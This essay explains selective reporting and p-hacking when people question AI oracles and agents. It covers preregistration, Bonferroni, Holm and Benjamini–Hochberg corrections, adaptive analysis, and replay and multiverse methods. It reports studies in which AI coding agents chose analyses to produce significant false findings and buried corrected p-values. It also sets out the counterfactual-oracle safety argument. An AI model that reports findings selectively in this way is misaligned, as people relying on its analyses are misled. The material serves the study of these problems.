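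None of these experiments measured how often ordinary users ask again because they dislike an answer. The researchers chose the prompts, the beliefs and the number of runs, so their results show only what selection can achieve. Newsom's repeated queries became known because he published them. A company that runs a chatbot could count how often its users repeat a question, but the count would include people who only wanted a clearer reply and miss anyone who took the same question to a competitor.

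## Committing to the question in advance

If the town council had known exactly what the official would ask about the bridge, and how many times, the official could not have quietly asked again after hearing "no". Scientists use the same idea against p-hacking. In preregistration, they publicly fix the question and the method before they see any result, usually by filing a dated document with an online registry. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the document and separate confirmatory analyses, which tested a prediction, from exploratory ones, which the researchers thought of later.

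Some registrations commit a researcher to much more than others. A basic one may record little more than the study's existence, which makes the study harder to hide but still lets the researcher choose among analyses. A pre-analysis plan also specifies the outcomes, data-cleaning rules and statistical tests, which rules out the scientific equivalent of prompt shopping. If it fixes the sample size as well, it rules out collecting data until the result looks right. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Researchers then have much less reason to abandon null results, as many TESS researchers did.

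### Evidence from registered studies

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have announced more successes if they had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results.

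Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison can't establish registration as the cause. Ordinary heart care also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running trials. In addition, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through.

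Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The 96% is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis had been true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, as researchers conventionally aim for, only about 80% of the papers would have found support. But authors choose whether to write a Registered Report, and they may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

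The amount of detail in a registration seems to matter a great deal. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Registered and unregistered trials had nearly the same distribution of results, including a suspicious excess just past the significance threshold. Registered trials with a full pre-analysis plan did better than those without one, as the share of their near-threshold results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower. Economists who write full plans may be more careful in other ways too, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

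Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as registered if its authors registered it at any time before it ended. The published version, *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), concludes that registrations often lack enough detail to constrain researchers. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an unpublished before-and-after study of medical journals that found compulsory registration made no difference to p-values near the threshold.

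Even a detailed plan achieves little unless somebody compares it with the finished paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them, the authors departed from their planned outcomes without saying so. Across all 67, the authors added 365 outcomes without declaring them.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter about its own trials and replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes had altered any conclusions, and some were presumably harmless. But a doctor who trusts a trial because it is registered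 is assuming that someone has compared the published report with the registration, and often nobody has.

### A plan for questioning an oracle

A plan for questioning a language model has to cover choices that a drug trial doesn't involve, such as which model and prompt to use. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to no effect to estimates that moved away from the number. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

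Vaccaro's template asks researchers to fix the exact model version, the full text of the prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for retries and exclusions. The council could apply the same approach before it asks about the bridge:

| Choice to fix | The council's plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Will the new bridge open to traffic by 30 June? Answer yes or no." | Rewording until the answer is "yes" |
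| Context | The contractor's latest progress report, in a new conversation each time | Adding hints or choosing favourable documents |
| Model version | One dated version, named in full | Shopping among models |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 | Shopping among settings |
| Number of draws | 11 | Asking again after an unwelcome result |
| Stopping rule | Complete all 11 draws; retry an unreadable answer once, then count it as "no" | Stopping at a convenient moment |
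| Decision rule | Hire the ferry unless at least six answers are "yes" | Deciding afterwards what a mixed result means |

The town clerk publishes the plan, sends the prompts and logs every answer. If the oracle says "yes" with probability 0.2, the chance of at least six yeses in 11 draws is 1.2%. When the official could ask a second time, the council heard "yes" 36% of the time. A plan with a single draw would prevent the official from asking again equally well, but the chance of a "yes" would be 20%. The extra draws make the verdict depend less on luck, but they can't correct an oracle whose usual answer is wrong.

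The clerk has to hold the log because the official could otherwise run the whole plan ten times and hand in the best run. That would raise the chance of a "yes" verdict from 1.2% to about 11%. With a complete log, the council would see all 110 answers instead of 11, whereas the buyer of the supposed Vermeer didn't know how many questions the gallery had asked.

Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, offer a reporting checklist for research done with AI agents. It covers which agent the researchers used, what they told it, who made each decision, and whether they had preregistered the study. The agent drafts the answers from the project's conversation history, and the authors check them. This saves a lot of work, but sharing the transcripts is optional, and an author could leave out a session that went badly. An independent clerk protects better against such omissions.

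*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for language models, shows how strict a plan can be. The researchers registered the exact words that would follow each question and the hardware that would run the model. They also recorded a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. If they recorded any deviation from the plan, their rules required them to present every claim as a description, without a verdict. They did deviate, so the paper gives no verdict on that study.

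Some of these choices are outside the user's control. Providers may replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and related settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. The council can record the date and accept the default settings, but it should still decide the number of draws in advance. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which also has no adjustable temperature, three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the requirements, so a selector interested in one of those 10 could still gain by running the model again.

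Committing to a plan in advance doesn't prevent loaded questions. Xenophon could have registered his question about which gods to sacrifice to and followed the plan perfectly. But if he had published the question first, Socrates could have objected to it before Apollo answered.

### Testing in private first

Preregistration works well for a drug trial because nobody has the data yet, but the oracle is available before the question is registered. The official could try 50 wordings at home, find one that reliably produces "yes", and persuade the council to register it. The clerk would then follow the plan, and the log would contain nothing suspicious.

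Vaccaro discusses an objection by Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, fast experiments make hidden searches easier, so commitment is more necessary. That is true, but it doesn't show that registration helps if the search has already happened. Vaccaro therefore also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Honest researchers would comply, and some dishonest ones might hesitate to put a lie on record, but nobody can check what researchers tried in private.

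Thomas and colleagues propose a better approach, in which the researcher commits to a model that nobody outside the developer can test yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with precise criteria for eligible future models, and waits. Only the result from the first eligible model released after registration counts.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was AI-generated. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. No one had intervened between the two days, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted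 as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

A configuration that hacked one model usually failed on the next, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries (about 73% in both tasks). In March 2026 the researchers preregistered a test of their protocol. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20.

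Their results also show how much private testing still helps under the protocol. In the diary task, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration counted as hacks, and a configuration that had just hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time. Searching beforehand was therefore barely better than picking a configuration at random. Searching helped more in the review task, where the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%.

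The threshold for the diaries was very low, though. A coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues note that a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 diary hacks did. Many of the others may have been chance fluctuations, which would tend to disappear on the next model. The protection generally held when the researchers raised the thresholds, but this left fewer hacks to test.

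A more cunning researcher might register the configuration with the largest effect on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these attempts, and it detected real effects about as well as a repeat test on the same model did.

The protocol remains vulnerable to someone who registers many plans and reveals only the one that works. If ten registered configurations each had an independent 27% chance of hacking the next model, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Some registries make this strategy harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a delay. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not work, because at least one of the 11 configurations hacked four of the six models released after the researchers' own registration.

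The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for a scientist but too long for a council that must book a ferry by Friday. The protocol also doesn't bind the developer's own staff, who can question a model before its release. The council could instead register a prompt that will include a document nobody has seen, such as the contractor's next progress report. The official could still look for a wording that tends to produce a "yes", but couldn't be sure it would work with the new report.

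### Deterministic answers

A deterministic oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating the question gains nothing. The main technical obstacle to building one is the effect of batching, which Thinking Machines identified. The company's 2025 solution slowed the system by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues presented a system that took 4% to 17% longer per token than ordinary service on the two models they tested. But the systems in general use still don't provide reproducible answers, according to *BlockLock* (2026).

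An oracle can be deterministic without always giving its most likely answer. LMSYS describes a system that lets users attach a seed, a number that determines the random draws, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even at a temperature above zero. But users who can choose the seed can try every number from 1 to 100 and keep the answer they like best, which amounts to resampling. The plan should therefore fix the seed, or the clerk should choose it at random.

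Making an oracle deterministic doesn't stop people from rewording their questions. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that the models' outputs varied markedly more when the researchers altered the prompts. Suppose a deterministic oracle answers "yes" to a fifth of the reasonable ways to ask about the bridge. An official who tries them in random order will need about five wordings on average to get a "yes". Asking the same question repeatedly of an oracle that answers "yes" at random 20% of the time would also take five tries on average.

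Determinism can also hide how uncertain an oracle is. If the council asks a question 11 times, random sampling might reveal that uncertainty by producing different answers, but a deterministic oracle would give the same answer every time. Determinism does make a log easier to check, because a sceptic can resend any recorded prompt and confirm the answer, as long as the provider still offers the same version of the model.

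### Leaving room to explore

A plan made too early can commit researchers to a bad question. A user who asks how long a visa takes, and is told how long it lasts, is right to reword the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that researchers first register how they will develop and test their prompts, then register the final prompts before the main study.

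The council could test several wordings on bridges that opened after the model's training data ends, keep the one that best predicts their opening dates, and register it for its own bridge. This is still selection, but it favours accuracy rather than a particular answer, provided nobody tries the wordings on the council's bridge first.

Vaccaro also accepts multi-stage plans, as long as researchers decide in advance what they will do if, for example, a pilot test is too difficult. Unplanned questions are also useful. If a clerk idly asks about the bridge's foundations and gets an alarming answer, the council should hear the answer and know that the question wasn't planned. Perhaps it should also ask an engineer.

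Writing a thorough plan takes time, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that this is hardest on researchers with little money or assistance. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't justify the effort. For example, a cook who asks for five recipes and picks the tastiest hasn't misled anyone. A plan is more worthwhile when the person asking has a stake in the answer and someone else has to rely on it.

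## Correcting for selection afterwards

Often nobody made a plan, or the plan left some choices open, so readers have to judge a result that someone picked from several. Statisticians have been devising corrections for this since the 1930s. Drug developers routinely need them because, according to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), most of their trials measure several outcomes.

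Suppose a company tests a supplement on five outcomes. Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but three standard corrections disagree about how many of them count:

| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| Mood | 0.011 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| Memory | 0.020 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.030, pass |
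| Weight | 0.045 | 0.010, fail | already stopped | 0.040, fail |
| Blood pressure | 0.300 | 0.010, fail | already stopped | 0.050, fail |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the set to at most 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate tests' chances. The estimate Np for repeated questions follows from the same reasoning.

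Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can find more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The later thresholds can be looser because, if sleep was a real effect, only four outcomes remain that could produce a false positive. If sleep was a false positive, the strict first threshold has already limited the chance of that.

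The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results it accepts. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/5, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. The limit holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones. The procedure suits a laboratory that screens hundreds of compounds and will retest the promising ones, but not a regulator deciding on a single drug.

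All three corrections need the number of tests. If the company reports only the mood result, its p-value of 0.011 looks significant, but a reader who knows about the other four tests can multiply it by five and get 0.055. Without that number, a reader can still work out how many tests would make the result non-significant. Here five are enough, whereas a p-value of 0.0001 would still be significant after correcting for 500.

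The Bonferroni correction can also be too strict, since it ignores overlap between tests. It would divide the significance threshold by 72 for the 72 analyses in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, although those analyses produced about as many false positives as 18 independent tests. No correction of this kind helps if a language model has mislabelled the data, which is why Baumann and colleagues recommended human labels.

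### Looking more than once

A researcher who tests the data after each batch of participants gets several tries at one question. With five equally spaced looks and a threshold of 0.05 each time, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Alpha spending divides the permitted 5% among the looks. A threshold of about 0.016 at each of the five looks keeps the total at 5%. This is looser than Bonferroni's 0.01 because each test reuses the earlier data. Another common rule allots almost none of the 5% to the early looks. Its threshold is about 0.000005 at the first look and 0.041 at the last, so a trial that runs to the end faces a final threshold close to the usual 0.05. The researcher has to choose in advance how quickly to use up the 5%.

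With e-values, the researcher can stop at any time instead of following a schedule. An e-value, such as the likelihood ratio for the supposed Vermeer, is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. This works because, by Ville's inequality, an e-value that the researcher updates with each new observation has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is no effect.

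For the woman who says she can predict coin tosses, we can test guessing against the idea that she is right 80% of the time. Each correct call multiplies the e-value by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each mistake multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Nine correct calls and three mistakes give 1.6⁹ × 0.4³, or about 4.4. The p-value for this record was 0.073 or 0.033 depending on her plan, but the e-value is the same either way. She can also keep going, and four more correct calls in a row would raise it to about 29. This flexibility requires stronger evidence, since a perfect record needs seven calls to reach 20, while five were enough for significance in a test of fixed length.

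Both methods assume that all the data stay in the calculation. A researcher who drops disappointing batches can defeat either of them.

### When each question depends on the last answer

People who question an oracle or a dataset usually read each answer before choosing the next question. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis, and ordinary corrections can fail badly when it happens.

The 1,000 programs that guessed at random show why. When the better half voted on the 10,000 questions, they scored about 57%. That is 14 standard deviations above chance, so the result still looks significant after its p-value is multiplied by 1,001, the number of tests. Yet the combined program would do no better than chance on new questions. The scores determined which programs voted, so different scores could have produced a different committee. There are 2^1,000 possible committees, and a valid correction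 would have to account for every one that the scores could have produced.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a partial solution. Researchers often keep back some data, called a holdout set, to check what they learned from the rest. The check is reliable once, but each reuse tells them something about the holdout that they can then exploit. Suppose an official develops wordings for the oracle on 1,000 finished bridges, while a clerk keeps another 1,000 in reserve. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the official and the reserve:

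1. For each wording, it calculates how often the oracle is right on the official's bridges and on the clerk's.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, say five percentage points plus some random noise, it returns the official's own figure. The official learns only that the wording did about as well on the hidden bridges.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the clerk's figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
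4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

If a wording scores 74% on the official's bridges and 72% on the clerk's, the official would usually get the reply "74%". If it scores 85% and 71%, the reply might be "70.4%", from which the official can tell that the wording suits only the visible bridges.

The noise protects the hidden bridges because overfitting often works by combining tiny advantages. Most programs in the winning committee had beaten chance by less than one percentage point. If noise hides differences of that size, nobody can find and combine them. Dwork and colleagues set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a data protection standard which requires that replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any reply. Replies that depend so little on any single bridge can't help the official fit the peculiarities of these bridges.

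The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of overfitted wordings grows more slowly than the square of that size. But with the constants in the proof, 1,000 questions and a budget of ten require about 17 million holdout records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every answer is within ten percentage points of the truth. Much smaller holdouts may work in practice, since the proof covers the worst case, but it does not guarantee this accuracy for the clerk with 1,000 bridges.

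A second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only "pass" or "fail". After 20 such answers there are about a million possible records of the conversation, so a Bonferroni correction for the next question would multiply by a million. If the algorithm stops after the second failure, only 211 records are possible, and multiplying by 211 is enough. Similarly, if a program rewords a prompt until one version succeeds, and receives only "no" after each failure, there is only one possible sequence of prompts, so multiplying by the number of attempts still works. A person who reads every full report learns far more than one bit each time, and their next prompt could be any of a vast number.

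No efficient method can remove this problem in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) considers a program that holds n records and answers questions about the population they came from. The program can accurately answer almost exponentially many questions by averaging over its records if the questions are fixed in advance, but if each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient program can stay accurate for more than roughly n³ questions. This limit assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

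*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n² questions. It can't be lowered much further, because *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, had given an efficient method for answering roughly n². When each record has about n² features, the limit applies even to a program with unlimited computing time, and the proof needs no assumption about cryptography.

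The proof uses a technique against film piracy. A studio can put a different watermark in each customer's copy, designed so that a leaked copy identifies at least one culprit even if several customers combine their copies. Hardt and Ullman design questions whose accurate answers similarly reveal which records the program holds. Each round of about n² questions exposes one record. After nearly n rounds, the analyst knows almost the whole sample and can ask a question on which the sample badly misrepresents the population.

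That analyst knows the population from the start and is trying to cause an error, unlike an ordinary researcher. The result rules out a computationally efficient guarantee against every possible questioner, but it doesn't imply that ordinary follow-up questions will lead to errors. Kaggle contestants reused test sets for years with little overfitting.

### Replaying an AI analyst

A coding agent also chooses analyses after seeing results, but unlike a human researcher it can be reset and run again. *Inference After Coding Agents*, by Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, uses this to correct an agent's p-values.

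One study simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any of its 2,000 participants, and asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

The agents often corrected their own p-values, but unreliably. In a test with data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and used Holm's procedure, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the data, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. Correcting for 26 was enough to erase the finding, but 26 was still too few for a valid correction, because other data would have led the model to other analyses. In the simulated trials, the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline result.

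Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice depends on the result. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original code on each. They sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported, and an unfavourable group. Then they reset the agent, give it the original prompt and a subsample, and record whether it picks the same analysis. If p is the reported p-value, and the agent picks its analysis again in a fraction a₁ of favourable cases and a₀ of unfavourable ones, then

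corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

When there is no effect, a fraction p of all datasets look this favourable by chance. The formula uses Bayes' rule to give the same fraction among only the datasets where the agent would have chosen this analysis. If a₁ equals a₀, the result didn't influence the choice and the p-value stays the same.

In one application, the prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the "most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and led with the one that had the clearest estimate, a negative one, with a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then replayed it 1,000 times on random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. It picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The corrected p-value is

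0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030.

The corrected p-value is about 2.4 times the original and still significant. Bonferroni would have multiplied the original by six, the number of outcomes, and given 0.074. The replay correction is smaller here because the agent often chose this outcome even when the result was weak.

In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate fell from 98% to 5% after correction. With real data from three economics papers and a fake treatment, it fell from 97% to 6%. The method also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while replay confirmed the agent's finding 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

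Replay works poorly when an agent's choices are too varied to recur. In 19 of 99 simulated trials without an effect, no replay matched the original analysis, so no correction was possible. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. Someone who keeps adding replays until the corrected p-value is low enough is p-hacking the correction and would need a sequential method to account for this.

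Agents can behave very differently from one task to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported many false positives in the simulated trials, but on the minimum-wage data it picked its analysis about equally often in both groups and said leading with its smallest p-value would overstate the evidence.

### Comparing a result with the alternatives

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of reasonable analyses. To calculate it, they find the share of these analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. If the reported result is a typical draw, every m-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

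The Agentic Bootstrap estimates the range of possible results by having agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions analyse the data. A program logs everything the agents try, including the results they discard. For immigration and welfare, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the checks. The middle 95% of the results ran from strongly negative to significantly positive. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis affected the results more than chance in the data did.

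Miao and colleagues then placed 897 estimates by 42 human teams within this range. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of the estimates would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the teams' statistically significant estimates and 17% among the agents'. One team reported a very strong negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, so only about 66 of the 4,392 analyses could have given a result at least as negative.

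Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people use a wider range of methods than the agents do, which would make even honest human results look extreme by comparison. About a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never used. Gao and Xiao found a similar gap in finance, where 58% of human teams calculated relative changes from year to year and none of 150 agents did, though the instructions may have discouraged it.

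The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. Adding more agents with strong anti-immigration instructions would make a very negative estimate look more ordinary. Rebuilding the comparison with another company's agent changed little, as the two versions agreed on 93% of the human estimates with m-values below 0.05. But when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the assigned beliefs no longer separated the results, although they still did with the older Sonnet 4.6. Assigned beliefs may therefore add less variety in future. It is also more likely that Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear effect of a stated belief partly because they used newer models.

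In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible choices, run the combinations and report all the estimates, rather than only where one result falls among them. This used to be too much work for most teams. Gao and Xiao had AI agents do it for ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices for each paper, and another judged which were valid before any estimates existed, so the results couldn't influence the list. A third ran the combinations, 1,755 in all, and a fourth checked the code.

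The published effects usually kept their direction but often lost their significance. For two papers, no combination gave a significant result in the published direction, while 78% of combinations did for the main outcome of the most robust paper. A single choice could change the conclusion. One paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used its own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

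These percentages are not probabilities that the papers are right. They count near-identical analyses separately, are not corrected for multiple tests and omit any choice that no agent proposed. They also depend heavily on the agent that judged validity, which for three papers rejected the choice behind the published headline result.

| | Replay | m-value | Multiverse analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
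| Stays fixed | Agent and prompt | Data and question | Data and published claim |
| Varies | Data | Analysis | Analysis |
| Result | Corrected p-value | How unusual the result is | Share of analyses that agree |
| Work or cost in the examples | 1,000 runs for one immigration result | About $100 for the immigration question | $28 to $96 per paper |

These methods can give conflicting assessments of the same result. When Gunsilius and colleagues compared the think tank's finding with 811 analyses by their own agents, the finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, though replay had shown that the agent favoured it when it looked significant. Both assessments can be right, because an agent can choose an ordinary analysis for a bad reason. The full spread is the most useful of the three methods for a reader who wants to know how easily someone could have reached a different conclusion. Replay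 is better for deciding whether to trust a particular p-value, provided nobody tampered with the prompt.

### Rewording by a person

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the person wrote the prompt without using the data and didn't revise it after seeing results, which seriously limits when replay works. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same trading data and gets a significant rise only with the last, in which they tell the agent to count dollars instead of shares. Replay starts from that last prompt, so the agent counts dollars on every subsample, a₁ and a₀ are both 1, and the p-value doesn't change. Replay will find less selection the more exactly the final prompt specifies the analysis.

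The researcher can't repeat the process as if for the first time, because people remember what they have seen. A complete query log would at least show that there were 20 queries. Multiplying the p-value by 20 would be enough to correct for selection if the researcher had written all 20 prompts in advance, but not if each prompt drew on a close reading of the previous report.

The m-value and multiverse analysis have the advantage of not depending on the prompt that produced the original result, but someone still has to tell the new agents what to investigate. If the researcher asks them "Has dollar volume risen?", they will all measure dollars and the original result will look typical. Someone with no stake in the answer should write the question, preferably making it general enough to include shares.

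### Answers without p-values

Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg, alpha spending and replay all work with p-values, so none of them applies directly to a chatbot's forecast or its advice about a house. Reporting the spread is the easiest method to adapt. A buyer can word the question in several reasonable ways, ask each version more than once and count how many answers recommend the house.

Miao and colleagues suggest extending the m-value to other quantitative claims that depend on a choice of method, such as scores on AI benchmarks. It could be applied to forecasts in much the same way. Suppose the official reports that the oracle gives the bridge a 70% chance of opening by June. The clerk asks in 40 neutral wordings, five times each, and only 4 of the 200 forecasts are 70% or higher. The m-value is 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, so the official's forecast is unusual for this oracle. It could still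 be better than all 200, for example if the official's prompt included a relevant report that the clerk's prompts lacked.

E-values can be used with an oracle if someone knows how often it is right and keeps every answer. The clerk can estimate how often it is right by trying the official's exact wording on past bridges that the model hasn't seen. If the oracle says "yes" for 45 of 50 bridges that opened on time and for 40 of 50 that opened late, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A "yes" should then raise the council's probability of an on-time opening from 50% to only 53%. Unlike replay, this test can expose a loaded wording, because it compares the answers with what actually happened. It would miss a wording that gave a "yes" for this one bridge by luck. Thresholdout also suits this test, since it can limit overfitting to the past bridges while the official tries further wordings.

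Much everyday advice has no record of how it turned out. Nobody can look up whether a thousand earlier users were right to forgive a friend, so someone who doubts that advice can only find out how often the oracle gives it.

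## The safety argument for oracles, premise by premise

Registered plans and statistical corrections restrain the people who question an oracle. A defender of oracles could reply that those people were never the worry, because the case for an oracle is about the machine. That case is easier to judge when its steps are written out:

1. The oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. The oracle has no stake in the effects of its answers.
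3. So the oracle does not choose any answer for its effects.
4. A hard-to-reach outcome requires answers that someone or something chose for their effects.
5. So using the oracle does not steer the world towards a hard-to-reach outcome.

A hard-to-reach outcome is one that would be very unlikely to happen unless something were aiming at it. A single wrong forecast could leave a town without a ferry for a month, but a string of unrelated wrong forecasts would hardly ever give one company control of every ferry in the country.

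If the oracle has no stake in its effects, it doesn't choose answers for their effects. But the argument's conclusion is about the answers people use. In the earlier notation, an oracle with hidden goals could distort D(a | x), the distribution of answers it gives. An oracle without goals does not distort D, but what happens in the world depends on Q(a), the distribution of answers people use, and the selector controls the step from D to Q. When the official asks again after each "no", the council receives a "yes" because the official wanted one, even though the oracle had no purpose in giving it. The argument therefore holds for the oracle but not for the oracle and the selector together. Picking one of N answers makes an outcome at most N times as likely, but a chain of such choices can increase its probability far more.

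In the extreme case, as in Wiblin's example, the people who choose the questions turn the oracle into an agent. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. In one entry in *Contest*, headed "Superintelligent Agents", the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and then someone does it. The committee can recommend further questions, such as what would happen if the next action were X. After the committee has asked about several actions, it asks what it would recommend given all the predicted consequences. According to the entry, this amounts to a kind of quantilizer.

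### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't assume that an oracle lacks a stake in its effects. They try to remove the stake through the reward. After each question, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

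R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns the most by forecasting F for a world in which nobody reads its answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, checked this design by drawing arrows from causes to effects. With an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the world and the world affects the reward, so the system could gain by predicting a bankruptcy that happens because the prediction scares off investors. With a counterfactual oracle, no arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when they don't. The system therefore never has both the incentive and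 the ability to influence the world at the same time.

Their diagrams contain only one decision, the system's answer. A selector who decides which answers to publish would add a second. Selectors have both the incentive and the ability whenever people read the answers, and setting the oracle's reward to zero doesn't affect them.

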